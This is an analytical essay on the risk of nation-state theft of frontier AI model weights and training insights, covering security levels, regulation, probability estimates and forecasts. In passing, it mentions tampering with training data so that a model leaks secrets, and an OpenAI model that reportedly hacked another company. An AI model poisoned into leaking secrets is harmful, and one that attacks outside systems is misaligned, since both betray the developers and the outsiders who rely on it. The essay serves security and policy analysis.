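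Most of the 44 attack vectors the researchers list also apply to weights. Of the six new ones, four involve watching people or drawing information out of them, one concerns former employees, and in one an attacker tampers with training data so that a model gives secrets away. The experts worried most about human sources, including employees who accidentally say too much at a conference. They also rated several vectors as feasible for amateurs, because these depend more on the victim's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

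The recorder that prosecutors say an engineer hid at OpenAI could not have captured a model's weights, but it might have picked up several valuable insights from a meeting of executives or researchers.

Stolen insights can be very valuable. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a thief who gained a full year of progress could get the same result with roughly a third of the computing. A theft would usually gain less than that, because rivals discover or publish many of the same methods. China has the engineers and data to use stolen methods but fewer advanced chips than it wants, so methods that save computing would be especially useful there.

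A few AI companies also have to protect what their models discover. According to Faisal, the NSA warned on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) adds that the American authorities did not consider the threat immediate or widespread. A mathematical discovery may take up only a few pages, so it is as easy to carry away as a training method.

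Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose dividing insights among separate groups, so that few people know all of them. Their first two security levels mostly extend ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of information and a programme against insider threats. At the top two, a developer may have to isolate its facilities and restrict remote work, travel and communication. AI tools make it harder to keep insights separate, because a coding assistant that can read every project may reveal one team's secrets to another.

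Researchers learn a lot from colleagues on other projects, so these restrictions would probably hurt more than equally strict rules for weights. The RAND team suggests that a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights. That seems sensible for most insights, which lose their value as others catch up, but riskier for the few that would let a rival build a dangerous model.

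### What stronger protection would cost

Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen thinks the companies need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models. Delays have already occurred at Anthropic, before a training run, and at OpenAI, after one of its models hacked another company.

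The delay that security measures cause is probably a bigger obstacle than their price. A company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing can afford guards, background checks and better locks, but it can't easily make up the months in which a competitor moves ahead. A company acting alone will also tend to do too little, because it suffers all the disadvantages of a slower pace, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people.

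New buildings and chips take even longer. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. It thinks the buildings and equipment can't be added at short notice, and chip makers have to include the security features before finalising a design. TIME also reports that many generators and transformers for data centres come from China, which could hold up deliveries.

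The models that need this protection may be built before it is available. The draft standard cites a January 2026 remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation on its own, which would mean early 2027 to early 2028. If both dates hold, a developer would have such a model for months or years before having anywhere suitable to keep it. The developer could then accept weaker protection or postpone the model.

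Forecasts like Amodei's may well be wrong, but that is not a good reason to wait. Ordering chips with better security, or leaving room for shielding in a new building, is a small burden compared with discovering in 2028 that neither is available. Moving all research onto an isolated network is expensive from the first day, so it makes more sense to prepare for it now and do it only when a model justifies it.

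### Whether governments should require it

Neuberger told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) argues more broadly that developers working towards very advanced AI resemble private nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories more than ordinary businesses. On this view, rules that only require companies to disclose their practices are nowhere near enough.

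A Californian law adopted in 2025 required large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it set no minimum level of security. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, adopted the same year, went further and called for signatories to protect their models against insiders and non-state attackers. Its wording on state attackers was vaguer, and Meta refused to sign it.

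*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would give government agencies six months to define and publish hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. The hazard levels would rank models by the harm they could do, while RAND's security levels rank defences by the attackers they can stop. Regulators would therefore still have to decide which models need protection from which attackers.

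Nuclear security is a useful comparison, but it does not support making AI companies responsible for all of their own defense. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission specifies the kind of attack a power plant must be able to defeat, and tests each plant with mock assaults at least every three years. The owners pay for the guards, but the rules do not require them to defend a plant against a foreign government, because that is the job of the military and the intelligence agencies.

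Defence contractors, by contrast, have to protect secret information to government standards, and the government vets their staff at its own expense. A contractor that fails its inspections can lose access to that information and therefore its contracts. These mandatory rules raise the minimum level of security, but they don't make a company safe from states. Both the theft of the F-35 data and Peter Williams's theft of hacking tools happened in this industry.

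A fixed list of rules can also become outdated, because attackers change their methods faster than regulators change their rules. A company that has satisfied the inspectors may then stop looking for other gaps. Regulators could reduce the problem by testing whether skilled attackers can reach the weights, as the nuclear inspectors do with their mock assaults, instead of only checking for required controls.

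### What governments would have to supply

Companies can't provide some protections on their own, however strict the rules. Rosen wants the US government to give AI developers classified assessments of the threats they face and access to its specialists. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service has approached a particular employee, which no background check would reveal. Constantin reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have hired people from intelligence agencies, but former officials can't bring the agencies' current files with them.

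The draft SL5 standard mentions other gaps of this kind. Only the government and its contractors can use encryption devices with the NSA's highest certification or the official programme for trusted chip production. Government clearance would be a stronger check on staff than any a company can run, but it generally requires American citizenship, and many leading researchers in the United States come from abroad. The draft does not yet specify how a company should screen them to an equivalent standard.

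Government help would not guarantee protection either, because the agencies that would advise AI developers are targets too. On the day of the Financial Times story, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaking into several American agencies, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The hackers reportedly reached sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. These are suspicions that unnamed officials described to the newspaper.

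Splitting the work between developers and the government seems more promising than leaving it all to either. Developers can reach SL3 with measures they already know how to build, so there seems to be little reason for the public to pay for that or for it to stay voluntary. To protect against states, the government would have to contribute intelligence, vetting and some equipment, and could reasonably ask for stricter security in return. In both cases, someone independent needs access to the companies' internal systems. Without that access, a regulator would face the same objection that Anthropic made to RAND's ratings.

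## How far past cases support an estimate of the risk

Outsiders can't estimate the risk directly by counting how often states have tried to steal something like model weights and how often they succeeded. They don't know about most of the attempts, and the ones they do know about are not a representative sample.

### Why the known cases give no success rate

Attackers look more successful than they are because companies rarely report failed attacks. Often companies don't notice them, and when they do, they have little reason to tell anyone. The public learns of a failure mainly when prosecutors bring a case, as with the attempt to recruit an engineer at General Electric, or when a company such as Cloudflare publishes an account.

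Many successful operations also stay hidden, which makes theft look rarer than it is. RAND's experts knew of so many undisclosed state attacks that RAND concluded anyone who studies only detected operations will underestimate how often advanced attacks happen and how feasible they are. Outsiders can't check what the experts said, but it fits a 2013 Washington Post report, cited by RAND, that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, very few of which are publicly known.

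Correcting for unreported successes but not unreported failures can make an estimate of the success rate less accurate. Suppose a state attacks 100 companies and gets into 10, but the public hears of only five successes and one failure. The apparent success rate is 83%, while the true rate is 10%. If someone then uncovers the other five successes but none of the other 89 failures, the apparent rate rises to 91%.

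Official counts of attacks don't measure how many succeeded. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports one such count, for Britain in early 2026. One of the few cases with figures for both attempts and successes comes from Anthropic, which disclosed in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. A single campaign against a mixed set of targets can't establish a success rate for attacks on AI developers.

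### How repeated attempts add up

A low chance of success on each attempt gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If n independent attempts each have a chance p of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | Almost 100% |

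Nobody knows p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. RAND's feasibility scores, which assume an ordinary technology company, come closest to a published value, but the lowest score covers any chance up to 20%. Over twenty attempts, the chance of at least one success could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 99%.

Real attempts aren't independent either, because attempts on the same company all face the same defences, and nobody may know in advance how good those are. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the defences are sound and no attempt can work, and a 50% chance that they are weak and each attempt has a 10% chance of success. A single attempt still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is only 44%, and it can't exceed 50% however many attempts there are.

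Learning can have the opposite effect. If the attackers' chance of success starts at 5% and rises by half a percentage point after each failure, they have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. But defenders also learn from failed attempts, if they notice them. Cloudflare replaced thousands of credentials after an intrusion, so anyone who came back would have had to start again.

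### What the absence of a known theft is worth

As with Google after Aurora, a lack of public evidence is reassuring only if a theft would probably have come to light. Spies often stay in a network for months before anyone notices, and outsiders would see few signs of a stolen model that a state runs in private. A victim may also keep quiet about a theft it has discovered.

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, reports a poll of ten people at an AI security workshop. They estimated a 46.9% chance that the American government would learn of a state's theft of weights within a month of its happening. If half of those discoveries soon became public, which is only a guess, the public would hear promptly of about 23% of thefts. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance of a recent theft, and then heard nothing, should lower that estimate only to about 25%.

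Older thefts have had more time to surface, so the lack of reported thefts is better evidence about the models of 2023 than about those of autumn 2026. But the older models matter least, because anyone can now download a better model for free.

### The AI 2027 forecast

*Security Forecast* supplements *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, in which China steals the leading American company's most advanced model in early 2027. Dean expected that company to have reached level 3 by then, a security level that is not meant to stop a state.

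Dean assumed that around 1,000 people at a leading company could work with the weights, and that until 2026 the company would gain more from this broad access than from better security. By then its models would be speeding up AI research, making its lead more valuable to both the company and a thief. The company would restrict fast connections out of its data centres, but too late and too loosely to keep China out.

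| Forecast of April 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Level 3 at the leading American company by December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly at or just below level 3 |
| China starts to unify its AI companies around mid-2026 | American agencies were still accusing six separate companies in September |
| China steals the leading American model in early 2027 | Too early to judge |
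| Level 5 by December 2027 | Too early to judge, though the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029 |

The forecast of level 3 security has held up well, judging by the reviews described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). A finer-grained version gave 3.3, which now looks slightly optimistic. The comparison is loose because Dean defines each level as a 95% chance of stopping the matching attackers from stealing the weights in under two months, and RAND's definitions include no such figure. A roughly correct forecast of the defences also doesn't show that the theft will happen, because the theft is part of a fictional scenario and depends on China deciding to carry it out.

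### What security specialists expect

Dean also reports a poll from a November 2024 workshop in Berkeley. Of the 27 people who answered, 21 agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most people do, and their answers don't give a specific probability of theft.

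If the risk is the same every year, a 50% chance of theft over five years requires only about a 13% chance each year. At that rate, there is a 76% chance of no theft in the first two years, so two years without one, even if everyone could be sure of it, would hardly count against the majority's view.

Dean's forecast uses a historical case to set one number. It starts from the assumption that 0.5% of the employees with access to the most important secrets are compromised, roughly the share of spies among the top 1,000 people on the Manhattan Project. If that rate applied independently to each of 200 researchers, the chance of at least one spy would be about 63%. The ten people in the smaller poll gave 51% for an American government project that had chosen its researchers to avoid spies. The two figures are close, but one wartime project is weak evidence for a general rate, particularly because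 some of its spies acted out of sympathy for an ally.

### Whether any defence could hold for two years

People debating AI security online have disagreed about whether SL5 is possible. One side took SL5 to mean that a top-priority Chinese operation would have an 80% to 90% chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. If the operation made twenty independent attempts in that time, each would need to have only about a 0.5% to 1% chance of working.

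A critic with experience of formal security work thought no measures could achieve this for a file that people are using, other than never creating the model. The critic argued that RAND's list leaves out some standard spying techniques, and that even perfect enforcement of the rules would not help if the rules had gaps. The critic also predicted that companies would refuse the strictest isolation and supplier requirements, then adopt something weaker and call it equivalent.

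The dispute was partly about the meaning of "top-priority". The critic first took it to mean one of the whole Chinese state's three main goals, while the other side meant one of its three most important cyberattacks of the year. But the critic expected the defence to fail even against the smaller effort. The prediction about companies seems the strongest part of the argument, because it needs no assumptions about secret techniques, and Microsoft and others have left gaps in rules they already had. The claim that no defence could work is harder to support, because nobody has built a complete SL5 system and so there is no record of one failing.

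### How AI has changed attack and defence

Most of the well-documented intrusions happened before AI could do much of an attacker's work. In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI would almost certainly keep making parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient. In June 2026, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, gave a similar warning in a letter in August, although Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) notes that the letter did not commit them to any action.

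On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

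The abilities behind these attacks are still improving. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) was published on 1 December. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw.

Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security at Meta, told the podcast ChinaTalk that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers. Google, for example, had used it to find and fix thousands of flaws, apparently before anyone could exploit them. He also expects AI to monitor networks far more closely than human staff can.

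Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, thinks attackers will gain more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. Beyond that, the agency's annual review expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" if they invest, because they control the systems they protect and can decide what counts as normal behaviour (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). That advantage should be especially large for model weights, since hardly anyone has a good reason to move terabytes of them out of a data centre.

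AI probably changes the risk of theft mainly by increasing the number of attackers. Saxe guessed that Operation Aurora took perhaps dozens of people, and doubted that the best state programmes are short of staff. Weaker programmes may gain more from AI, because it can replace operators who would take a decade to train. Past cases may therefore be a fair guide to what the leading cyber powers can do, but a poor guide to how many other states could attempt the same thing. AI that fixes software flaws quickly may shrink the leading powers' stocks of zero-days, but it does much less to stop attackers from bribing employees or intercepting equipment.

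### The case that the risk is overstated

A state that steals weights takes a serious risk for a gain that may last only months. Open-weight models are close behind the frontier, and researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) say that China's embrace of them is closing its gap with the United States. An intelligence agency that wants a model for hacking can take an open one and modify it however it likes, without breaking into anything. Saxe expects national militaries to train open models further for this purpose. Distillation can supply some of what the open model lacks.

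A state that stole weights could also lose an access route that took years to prepare, and could face sanctions. Its spies could instead look for training methods, which are far easier to copy out and stay useful for later models. Stealing the weights would mean moving terabytes of data out of a company that has good reason to watch for such transfers.

The famous cases may also make states look more formidable than they usually are. The NCSC's review found that even state-linked hackers often used flaws that already had a fix, and Saxe makes the same point about attackers in general. A developer close to SL3 should already have patched most of those flaws. On this view, there has been no known theft because states have had higher priorities.

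This argument is a good one for models already on sale, and may well explain why no theft has come to light so far. It is less convincing about what would happen if a state made weights a priority. Attackers use simple methods because those methods work, and they may have better ones in reserve. Russian intelligence, for example, guessed a password at Microsoft only a few years after a more sophisticated attack in which it tampered with SolarWinds' software.

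A state's priorities can also change faster than a developer can rebuild its data centres. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but AI may change which targets would provide it. Saxe recalled that the American government had temporarily blocked the release of two models because of their hacking abilities. A model that one government considers too dangerous to release is an obvious target for another. The substitutes also work least well for unreleased models.

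The chance of a theft in a given year is the chance that a state makes a serious effort multiplied by the chance that the effort succeeds. If, for illustration, the first is between 10% and 50% and the second is between 50% and 90%, the chance of a theft is between 5% and 45%. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about whether a state will try. Past thefts of email, source code and aircraft designs are much better evidence of what states can do than of how much they want model weights.
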